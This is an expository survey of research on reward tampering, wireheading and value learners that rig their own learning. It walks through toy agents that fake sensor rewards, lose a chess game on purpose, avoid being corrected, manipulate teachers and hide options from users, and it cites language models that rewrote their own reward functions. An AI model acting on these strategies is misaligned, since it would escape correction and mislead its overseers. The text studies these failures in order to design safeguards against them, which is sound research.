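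A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more worrying example. Designers want an agent to ask before acting, so they make every function it might adopt score asking two points higher than acting without permission. The agent considers giving someone heroin. If it gives the drug without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a function that scores 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a function that scores −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. The agent gives the heroin without asking because 5 is more than 1, even though both functions score asking higher.

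The reader suggested that the agent should choose by its current estimate of the reward function and update only after acting. This would stop the agent from relying on future changes to its own values when it chooses. But the agent would also stop considering how an answer could improve its later choices, which is the same error that kept the sandwich drone from asking where to deliver. The reply under the post raised a different problem, that even the current estimate depends on the agent's past actions.

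### What counts as a fact about the person

Like Christiano, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that an agent would rig its learning if it reasoned properly about the whole situation. In the discussion under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, he traced rigging to designs in which a clever controller chooses actions and a separate, fixed estimator infers the reward function. The controller can use knowledge that the estimator doesn't use, which is the same mismatch as between P₁ and P₂.

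An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's reward function, which stays fixed throughout an episode and which the machine doesn't know. Shah argued that an optimal policy in such a game must respect conservation of expected evidence about the reward function, so it can't rig what it learns. A machine with a poor model of people might still wrongly conclude that someone loves heroin, but it wouldn't give them the drug *in order to* reach that conclusion. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops ways of solving assistance games, similarly argues that these games could remove the incentives to deceive that arise when developers train AI assistants on human feedback.

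Shah has described what Armstrong and colleagues call an uninfluenceable process, and they agree that such a process can't be riggable. The post's author replied that the agent need not be tricking any part of itself. An agent that assumes people are roughly rational, and can predict that someone given heroin will ask for more, will see giving the drug as an efficient way to satisfy them.

A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* found an even simpler case, in which an agent's only candidate function counts how much its teacher smiles. That function has probability 1 after every history, so no action can change its probability, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with something that causes smiling. The reader concluded that an agent can manipulate its teacher even when its learning process is uninfluenceable in the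 mathematical sense, and that designers would need further constraints to stop it from tampering with the teacher's mind.

The objection is correct about the agent's behaviour, but it concerns a different fault. The smile-counting agent has the wrong goal and never had anything to learn. The Cake or Death agent has the same fault when we describe it by its single combined function. The agent can't influence that function, but the function still gives it a reason to control what it hears. So designers have to keep the agent's actions out of P(R | μ) and also make sure that no function R rewards the agent for changing what people say or feel. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable help only with the first of these tasks.

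### The child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested their analysis by simulating the child's problem on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Some money, worth 10 by the banker function, is directly above the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 by the doctor function, is directly below. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits settles its goal. If it visits neither, each function keeps a probability of one half.

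The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation from repeated trials. There were 36 situations, one for each combination of the agent's 12 possible squares and three possible goals ("banker", "doctor" or undecided). The agents explored by acting at random a tenth of the time, and each trial lasted at most ten turns. The experimenters ran the learning process 1,000 times in each setting. They compared the standard agent with a reference agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her, whether or not it did, so its learning was uninfluenceable. They also used the mother's answer to define the true score.

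| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own rule | True score | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

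When the mother is certain to say "banker", the reference agent goes straight up to the money. The standard agent spends four extra turns walking to her and back, because under its rule the banker function becomes certain only after it hears her say so. The direct route would score 0.4 more under either function, so the detour is a small example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent refuses to ask. If it visited the father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, the banker function keeps half the weight, and taking the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. This is Cake or Death again, with money in place of the three deaths. The agent can rig the process here because it can choose not to ask. In the original example, the child had to ask somebody, so it could not change the answer if both parents would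 say "doctor". The refusal also depends on how much easier the banker's goal is. With the other numbers unchanged, taking the money without asking beats asking only if the money is worth more than 1.6.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent prefers the father because he is closer. It reaches him and returns to a prize in three turns, for an average score of (9.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 5.2. The reference agent takes five turns because it goes to the mother, and it averages 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the standard agent fetches the wrong prize and its true score is −0.3, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. That figure depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as right. If they had chosen the father, it would have been 5.2. The loss arises because the original rule didn't settle which parent's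 answer should count.

The 1,000 runs add little to the theory, because every score in the table follows from a few lines of arithmetic, but they do show that an agent can arrive at these policies without planning to manipulate anyone. The Q-learning agent learned to avoid the question because trials in which it asked scored lower. It did so without reasoning about parents or predicting what they would say. An evidence rule with this flaw can therefore produce evasive behaviour through ordinary trial and error, in an agent far simpler than the ones Dewey had in mind.

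We can't infer from the simulation how often trained systems will behave this way. The experimenters wrote the evidence rule and included a record of the agent's current goal in each situation, whereas a large neural network may have neither in a recognizable form. The agent also repeated its short life many times, while the theory concerns an agent that learns its goal and pursues it in a single life. Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing the methods next on common benchmark problems. They also asked whether a process might be "almost unriggable" but easier for people to specify and to change while the agent is running.

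## Is manipulating the evidence a form of reward tampering?

A robot that increments its own reward register is wireheading. The child who asks whichever parent will name the easier career is harder to classify, because the child has no reward register and follows the parent's answer faithfully. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 model connects the two cases because its agent learns its values from rewards.

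### Rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter call the design value reinforcement learning. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the world, s. Its principal has a utility function u*, unknown to the agent, and sends a reward equal to the state's utility, u*(s), called the inner reward. In chess, the principal could be a judge who sends 1 when the agent wins, −1 when it loses and 0 otherwise.

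The agent doesn't see the inner reward. It sees the observed reward,

r = d(u*(s))

where d, the delusion, describes what the agent's sensors do to the judge's signal. Working sensors pass the signal on unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report 1 whatever happens, d turns every inner reward into 1. The condition of the sensors is part of the state, so the agent can allow for it when predicting what it will observe.

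To learn, the agent starts with a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions and treats the observed reward as if it were the inner one. It keeps the candidates that assign r to the state s, in their old proportions, and discards the rest. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where B is the agent's forecast and the sum runs over states, rewards and candidates. A plain reward maximizer uses the same forecast but scores each future by its reward:

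V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

The two values turn out to be equal. Take any state and any reward, such as a lost game with an observed reward of 1. The only candidates left are those that give this loss a utility of 1. However the agent divides its belief among them, their average is also 1. In general,

Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

and putting r in place of this sum turns the first formula into the second. So the agent wireheads whenever a reward maximizer would. Designers who replace "maximize reward" with "work out from the reward what is valuable, and maximize that" have not changed the agent's choices at all. Everitt and Hutter call this version unconstrained, because they go on to restrict which actions the agent may take.

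### Losing at chess on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also set its reward sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to the neutral position. The normal one, which is the true one, has probability 2/3 and gives −1 to a loss. The reversed one has probability 1/3 and gives 1 to a loss.

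| What the agent does | Reward it expects to observe | What it will then believe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | normal 2/3, reversed 1/3 | 0 |
| Loses, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | whichever function fits the reward | −1/3 |
| Loses, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | reversed, for certain | 1 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The reversed function gives a reward of 1 after a loss and the normal function never does, so

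C(reversed | loss, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0) = 1

The agent therefore loses deliberately, fakes the reward and becomes certain that losing was good. By the true function, it has chosen the worst available outcome. A much stronger prior for the normal function wouldn't help, because even if the reversed function had started with a probability of one in a thousand, the faked reward would still have made the agent certain of it.

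The value learner loses on purpose because faking a reward of 1 from the neutral position would gain it nothing. A reward maximizer would value that fake reward as highly as one faked after a loss. But neither of the value learner's candidate utility functions gives the neutral position a utility of 1, so a reward of 1 there would contradict both, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Everitt and Hutter give this option a value of 0, since both candidates rate the position at 0. The equality between the two agents therefore holds only where some candidate fits the reward. Here the exception makes the value learner more destructive than the reward maximizer, because it has to bring about a state that some candidate rates at 1. If its candidates had included a function that gives every state a utility of 1, it would not have needed to lose.

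The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. Agents that infer goals from what their principal does (inverse reinforcement learning) or ask the principal what to do (one version of apprenticeship learning) can also gain by falsifying their evidence. However, the exact match with reward maximization holds only when the evidence is a reward, since a principal's chess move, for example, isn't a number the agent could maximize.

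### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines reward tampering as an agent changing its objective to fit the world, instead of changing the world to fit its objective as it normally would. If a chess program rewrote the code that awards points, that would be reward-function tampering. If it stopped a judge from correcting a faulty scoring rule, or persuaded the judge to praise bad play, that would be feedback tampering. Giving the scoring code a false picture of the board would be input tampering.

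The first version of that paper counts these as three separate problems. A later version treats feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering, because a reward function that people keep updating is the output of a process that learns from their feedback. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes the resulting two-way division as common.

Another version of the grid with rocks and diamonds shows how an agent can tamper by avoiding something. The reward is now

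θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, but the program starts with the two values swapped. If the agent passes the tile where its user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles each flip the sign of one number. An optimal reward maximizer sets both numbers to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The designers also intend the agent not to walk around the user, so an agent that detours to escape correction is tampering even if it never touches the numbers. By the same standard, the Cake or Death agent tampers when it declines to ask, if its designers meant it to ask.

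Gaming exploits a mistake in the objective without changing the objective. Suppose the delivery robot earns a point each time it sets a parcel down on a doorstep. It is gaming the rule if it picks up the same parcel and sets it down a hundred times, but it is tampering if it edits the rule to award a hundred points per parcel. An agent may move from gaming to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes language models that were rewarded in increasingly gameable environments and then, in fewer than one per cent of cases, rewrote their own reward functions.

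It is harder to say whether an agent that fools a camera is tampering with its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* mentions a robotic gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The paper counts this as exploiting a badly specified reward and reserves "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. Yet gluing a picture in front of a camera is the standard example of input tampering, which the later version of the reward-tampering paper describes as a special kind of gaming. Papers also disagree on whether wireheading and reward tampering are the same thing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses both terms for direct manipulation of the reward channel, while *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator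 Stress Tests* (2025) lists them as separate categories.

It is more useful to ask which of these things each design has a reason to do:

| Design | Rewrite the rule | Influence people's feedback | Falsify the input | Game a badly written goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Observation-utility maximizer | no, if it correctly forecasts what its rewritten self would do | no, it learns nothing from feedback | only if its function counts false observations | yes |
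| Value learner | no, on the same condition | only if its evidence rule lets it gain by this | only if a likely candidate counts false observations | yes, if the evidence favours a badly written candidate |

The agent that loses its chess game on purpose is tampering with feedback, because it falsifies only the evidence about which utility function to use. It isn't tampering with the input, since both utility functions are given an accurate record of the game, including the loss.

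### Whether rigging is wireheading

Everyone would agree that faking a sensor reading is tampering. The child who chooses a convenient parent is a harder case, because the child fakes nothing. In 2015, Armstrong called this kind of behaviour motivated value selection. His *Rigging is a form of wireheading* argues that it still belongs with wireheading, and that value learners are especially prone to it. His reason is that a complete causal diagram has an arrow from the agent's actions to the supposed fact about the world that it seems to be learning. For example, the bot that is meant to find out whether users know the password can change that fact by telling them the password.

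One argument for Dewey's view is that a value learner has no reward signal to seize. It uses evidence to find out which utility function is right, not as an end in itself. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observes that agents without reward signals cannot be precisely analogous to the rat that pushed a bar to stimulate its own brain. *Value learners & wireheading* adds that the evidence rule is an abstract function, so an agent can't physically tamper with it.

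We can test this defence by giving the chess player an evidence rule that takes into account the condition of its sensor. A sensor fixed at 1 reports 1 whichever function is right, so the report is no evidence and the probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing with the sensor rigged is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. Dewey's view is correct for this agent. Everitt and Hutter consider such a rule and think it would probably solve the problem directly, but fear that designers won't be able to specify how every possible state of the sensors distorts the signal.

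So the defence depends on the rule, and equation (3) allows both good and bad rules. The same post that finds value learners safe from wireheading "in the traditional sense" also describes one that isn't safe. An AI has to flag every 9 in a set of handwritten digits. Its utility function is a neural network, retrained at each step on all past examples to give 1 to a correct flag and −1 to a mistake. If the AI scores its actions by the network it expects to have later, and people decide which flags were correct, it can gain by influencing those people. If it could make them approve of every flag, the retrained network would learn to score every flag at 1. The AI would have controlled the learning rule's inputs without changing the rule itself.

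*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the cases more exactly by tracing the causal routes from an event to the agent's utility. If every route passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can only want to influence the event to be better informed. If a route bypasses those decisions, the agent may want to control the event, and the paper counts this as a tampering incentive. The sandwich drone's question is of the first kind. The recipient's location determines which delivery is right, and the answer helps only by changing where the drone flies. The child's question is of the second kind, because the parent's answer determines which function will score the child's career, even if the child has no further decisions to make.

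Armstrong and colleagues call a riggable process "akin to" one with a feedback-tampering incentive, but the two are not quite the same. The chess player who swaps its reward functions before the coin toss has a tampering incentive although its process is unriggable, because the causal test counts any influence over the goal, even if the expected result stays the same.

A reader of Armstrong's post thought he was describing a more ordinary problem, and argued that all wireheading is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. The fault lies in what the bot measures, because "knows the password" is a poor stand-in for "has the owner's permission".

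This disagreement matters because the two diagnoses suggest different repairs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends a better specification against reward hacking as we now see it, and an agent that cannot control its reward signal against wireheading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also recommends a new reward for faults in the reward and new constraints for gaps in the environment, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. For the password bot, the reader's repair works at first. If the owner replaces the password with a personal list of members, the bot gains nothing by giving the password away. But if the bot could also pester the owner into adding names, that would restore Armstrong's arrow, even though the bot would now be measuring exactly what the owner meant by permission. A better measure can't remove the incentive when the goal depends on a decision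 that the agent can influence.

Whether rigging counts as tampering also depends on what the designers intended. The formal model of reward-function tampering needs a separate statement of how the reward function is supposed to change, because the same sequence of events could be an abuse in one design and normal operation in another. If a family meant that either parent's word would do, a child who picks the more convenient parent has broken no rule. Armstrong (2019) titled one of his posts *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*. The child's incentive is the same whether or not we call this tampering, since it gains 9 points by asking its mother.

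### Utility functions that favour delusion

The chess player wireheads indirectly, by moving its evidence towards an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter also consider direct wireheading, in which the agent's utility function assigns high utility to delusion. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the sensors drop out of the expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by rigging them. This is a simple version of Hibbard's argument for utility based on a model of the world, though Hibbard told them that his own functions were different in spirit.

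But a function can depend on the state of the world and still include the sensors. Everitt and Hutter's example is

u_RL(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′ is some ordinary utility function. By this function, a state is worth whatever the agent's sensors would report about it, so the best states are those in which the sensors always report the maximum. An agent with this goal wants to be deluded, and it needs no false evidence to reach that conclusion.

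Such functions are a problem in a value learner's pool because they fit every observed reward. Let u′ be the true utility function, so that u_RL is a copy of it that depends on the sensor readings. While the sensors work, the two functions give the same values, so no observed reward can distinguish them. Once the agent rigs the sensors, u_RL correctly predicts the faked reward and u′ doesn't, so the agent discards the true utility function.

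Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions like this may have too little prior probability to matter. That is reassuring only if the probability stays small. Suppose the true function and its copy each start at 0.01, and honest rewards gradually rule out all the other candidates. The two then have probability 0.5 each. A chess player that wins 70 per cent of its games and loses the rest expects 0.4 from honest play under either function. If it accepts a draw and fixes its sensor at 1, the true function gives 0 and the copy gives 1, for an average of 0.5. If it can rig the sensor and keep playing, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Both calculations hold the probabilities at 0.5, so the agent prefers delusion even without its beliefs changing further.

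Their tentative remedy is to limit how much the sensors can affect the agent's utility. The utility function would apply the same small rule to each short stretch of the agent's representation of the world and add up the results. The sensors occupy few of those stretches, so rigging them could change the total only slightly. If that change is at most ε, so is the agent's gain. This requires a representation laid out roughly like the world, with the sensors taking up only a small part. It also requires a principal who cares roughly equally about all parts of the world, so that a happy person counts the same in one place as in another.

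Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible and whether the remedy is needed, since a pool of all computable utility functions may carry no substantial risk. But that pool would contain a sensor-reading copy of every function. A prior that favours simple functions would give each copy less weight than its original, but unmanipulated evidence would never lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. If a copy began with half the weight of the true function, it would still have a third of the total weight after every other candidate had been ruled out.

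## Which designs remove the incentive, and what does each cost?

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* both look for designs in which tampering would gain the agent nothing. *Corrigibility* advises against relying on penalties for deception. If an agent gains by changing its programmers' minds, a penalty gives it a reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" missed. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* doesn't expect isolating or encrypting the reward program to hold against ever more capable agents.

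### Reading incentives from a diagram

The reward-tampering paper compares designs by drawing each as a causal influence diagram. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its utility, and circles are everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its utility. If every path from the variable to the utility runs through the agent's later decisions, as with the sandwich drone's question, the agent's only possible reason to control the variable is to get better information.

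If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, but there may be no incentive even when a path exists. For example, if a reward program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

In the grid where a user can correct the reward function, the agent's moves can affect its reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, as the designers intend, or through θ₁ and θ₂, the rewards per diamond and per rock, which start out swapped at −1 and 1. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Gathering the rocks then earns 2 per step, and gathering the diamond after a correction earns 1. A reward maximizer instead avoids the user and changes θ₁ to 1 itself, because it can then gather all three for 3 per step.

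### Scoring plans with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. His solution was to have the agent score every simulated future with its current reward function. At step k, an ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future states Sₜ, using the values θ will have at each future step, while Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ). Flipping θ₁ then gains it nothing, because it scores a diamond in the goal area at −1 whatever reward the program will assign later.

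This is Dewey's argument about rewriting U, and the result again depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. Suppose it predicts that it will obey whichever function it has later. If the user corrects it, it will then push in the diamond and leave the rocks out, which is worth −1 per step by its present function. Avoiding the user and gathering rocks is worth 2. So the agent doesn't change the numbers, but it does walk around the user to avoid being corrected.

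The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current function will direct all its later moves. A correction then doesn't change the score of any plan, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user. In the grid, the user stands on the agent's path and corrects it, and it gathers the diamond as intended. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there to be corrected. It also does nothing to protect its function from accidents, like the ignorant agent that might wreck its own program. Designers have to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its function or that people can change it.

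The choice of learning algorithm may unintentionally determine whether an agent takes future changes to its reward function into account. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow, so it may ignore such changes. SARSA, a related method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, and some variants may take the changes into account.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not its own future contents. The version that foresees its own change also assumes that the function carries no information about what will happen next. These assumptions can fail if, for example, others can read the agent's function, because the agent may then gain by changing it to show a willingness to cooperate. If people's reactions to a changed function would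 reveal something useful, the foreseeing agent may change it just to see how they react. Either version can also waste effort, for example by filling the goal area with rocks and clearing them out again after a correction.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* turns the idea into a safeguard for standard learning algorithms. When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, the safeguard trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

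In this paper's version of the grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. With the safeguard, the copy trained on the switched rewards pushes more rocks. The current reward model gives that behavior a low score, so the agent discards the experience and keeps gathering diamonds. The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The safeguarded agents performed the intended tasks about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

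The formal guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's current estimates are. If they are always within ε of a policy's true value, the safeguard rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.5, it could still accept an experience that lowers true performance by a full point, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

The agent also needs some initial data without any reward hacking, or it can't tell hacking from progress. For the gridworlds, the experimenters collected this data in copies of the environment where hacking was impossible. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the fault. In most tests, the safeguard also had access to the environment's true dynamics. For the gridworld where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, the experimenters supplied a model without this illusion.

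The safeguard evaluates every update using the agent's current values, as the foreseeing agent does. If the agent's initial data had wrongly rewarded rocks, the safeguard would probably discard the user's correction too.

### Learning the true reward function directly

In the direct learning design, the true values, θ*, are a hidden fact about the user, not numbers θ₁ and θ₂ in a program that the agent can reach. What the user says or does is evidence about θ*. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, as in Shah's assistance games.

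In the diagram, no path leads from the agent's moves to θ*. The user's evidence affects the reward only by changing the agent's later moves, so the agent's only incentive to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. This assumes that the evidence has no other effect on the world or the reward, and that θ* reveals nothing about how the world works. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good, and gathers the diamond. If the designers add a source of advice that the agent knows is untrustworthy, the agent ignores it.

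To know how far to trust the user, the agent needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each thing the user might say for each possible θ*. The agent can check its model of the grid against what it sees, but it never observes θ*, so it can't learn the likelihood from data and the designers must specify it.

Suppose the agent starts out 80 per cent sure that rocks are good and 20 per cent sure that diamonds are, and the user says "diamonds". If the designers specified that users are right nine times in ten, the agent weighs diamonds at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and rocks at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of diamonds rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so the agent gathers the diamond. If they specified that the user is equally likely to say "diamonds" either way, the probability stays at 0.2, and the agent gathers rocks despite the user's objection. It has no incentive to manipulate the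 user, but it gets this wrong because the designers specified the likelihood badly, even though it updates correctly.

One proposal derives the likelihood from the assumption that the user acts roughly rationally to get the task done. That likelihood no longer describes the evidence once the agent has tampered with it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss limiting the damage by getting feedback about a state from other states, so that the agent can still learn the right values when some of the feedback is corrupt. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so corrupt feedback can make the state look better than it is.

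Even with a perfect likelihood, the agent may seek more information than people want to give. The reward-tampering paper warns that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. In the grid, both candidate functions count only rocks and diamonds, so neither penalizes the user's distress.

### Hiding things for the user's benefit

An agent that shares a person's goals may still have reasons to control what that person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which neither side sees everything. An action interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for the assistant to interfere.

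One reason an assistant may interfere with what a person sees is that it knows something and can't say it. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, but only some of them work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can see which ones work, but it can only remove entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. It doesn't need to interfere for this reason if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty.

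Whether the assistant has withheld anything here depends on whether the person knows its policy. A person who does can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and so learns more than the full list would have shown. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense.

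An assistant may also misrepresent a person's options to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person must choose between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The person has only a weak preference between them but cares a great deal about the difference between ordinary and graphics computers. The assistant will later have to choose between those two types on the person's behalf. If it makes one of the computers look like a graphics computer, the person's choice reveals this stronger preference. The person and the assistant could avoid the deception by agreeing on a code beforehand, but people are unlikely to make choices that way. Letting them send messages to each other would also solve the problem. The direct learning guarantee doesn't exclude this behaviour, because misrepresenting the options makes the person's choice better evidence about θ*.

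Finally, people may choose better when they know less. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects the better setting to be worth 4. In a standard model of human error, the probability of choosing an option worth x over one worth 0 is eˣ / (eˣ + 1), so people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value:

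- with the summary, 0.982 × 4 = 3.93
- with the manual, 0.5 × (0.731 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.999 × 7) = 3.86

The assistant therefore shows the summary, although it gives less information.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, with 30,000 trials per setting. Each product's value was the sum of two random qualities. The person saw one quality of every product. The assistant saw the other quality of some products and could hide products before the person chose. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid lowered the average result. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounted to choosing for the person.

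In all these cases, the assistant interferes for the person's benefit, and a person who knows its policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But someone who doesn't know the policy can't tell from a shortened list alone whether the assistant is helpful or manipulative. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

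### Asking what people would have said

Designers who can't write a good likelihood could instead ask the agent to predict what people would have told it. Armstrong and colleagues describe three instructions: maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the reward that will be there in an hour, or the reward that would have been there in an hour "if we had not turned you on". Under the third, the agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

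Designers can repair any learning process P(R | h) in this way. They choose a safe default policy, π, and for each environment μ they average over the histories that π would produce:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's real policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The reference agent in the child's grid worked this way, and its default was to walk straight to the mother.

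In the rocks and diamonds example, the reward-tampering paper uses a default policy of going to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, so it gathers the diamond whether or not it visits the user. Its only possible incentive to influence the actual numbers in the program is to make them more informative about what they would have been under the default policy. This guarantee relies on the same assumptions as the one for the foreseeing agent.

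The agent can observe the numbers in the program, unlike θ*. It can therefore learn from experience how the user updates them, as long as the user would respond the same way in the imagined case.

The result depends heavily on the default policy. If the default were to stand still on the starting tile, the user would never have corrected the program, because the correction happens only when the agent visits. The agent would then conclude that it should gather rocks.

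A good default policy can still make the agent ignore real updates. Suppose the agent scratches the floor while pushing the diamond, and the user sets θ₁ back to −1 to stop it. Under the default policy, the agent would have stayed beside the user and the floor would be undamaged, so the user would have had no reason to object. The agent therefore still predicts θ₁ = 1 and keeps pushing.

Armstrong and colleagues add that designers may have to define words such as "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply, which is itself a hard problem. Both this design and direct learning can also require a lot of computation.

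These two designs have an advantage over scoring plans with the current function, because they let the agent prepare for different possible goals. An agent unsure whether it will need the diamond has a reason not to push the diamond into a corner where it can't get it out. The reward-tampering paper proposes combining this foresight with openness to correction. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody would change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to interfere.

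### Allowing only consistent actions

Everitt and Hutter leave the value learner's formula alone and restrict what it may do. Their agent has a forecast B of the reward it will observe and beliefs C about the true utility function, which also imply a probability for each reward. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

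Suppose the agent in the grid has a single move and can put either the diamond or a rock in the goal area. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores the diamond at 1 and a rock at −1, and 1/3 to the reverse. It can also fix its reward sensor at 1.

| Action | B's probability of observing 1 | C's probability of a reward of 1 | Value | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, honest sensor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
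| Rock, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | yes |
| Diamond, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | no |
| Rock, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | no |

With the restriction, the agent moves the diamond and leaves its sensor alone. Otherwise, it would rig the sensor and have no preference about which object it moved, because the faked reward would make it certain that it had moved the right one.

When B and C agree about every reward, they cancel, so the agent can't expect its beliefs about utility to move in a particular direction. Its formula for the value of an action then reduces to

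V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The agent can still learn, because a genuine reward of 1 for the diamond would make the agent certain that diamonds are good. The designers don't have to list the ways to tamper with the sensor or find it in the agent's model of the world.

The rule allows some broken sensors. If both utility functions assign 0 to an empty goal area, a sensor stuck at 0 shows what a working one would, so the agent may use it there. Everitt and Hutter say the rule also allows a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 in their chess example. But after a lost game, that sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, while C assigns that reward probability 1/3, so their definition excludes it. They expect a working sensor to stay intact because breaking one usually takes deliberate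 effort, which the agent has no reason to make.

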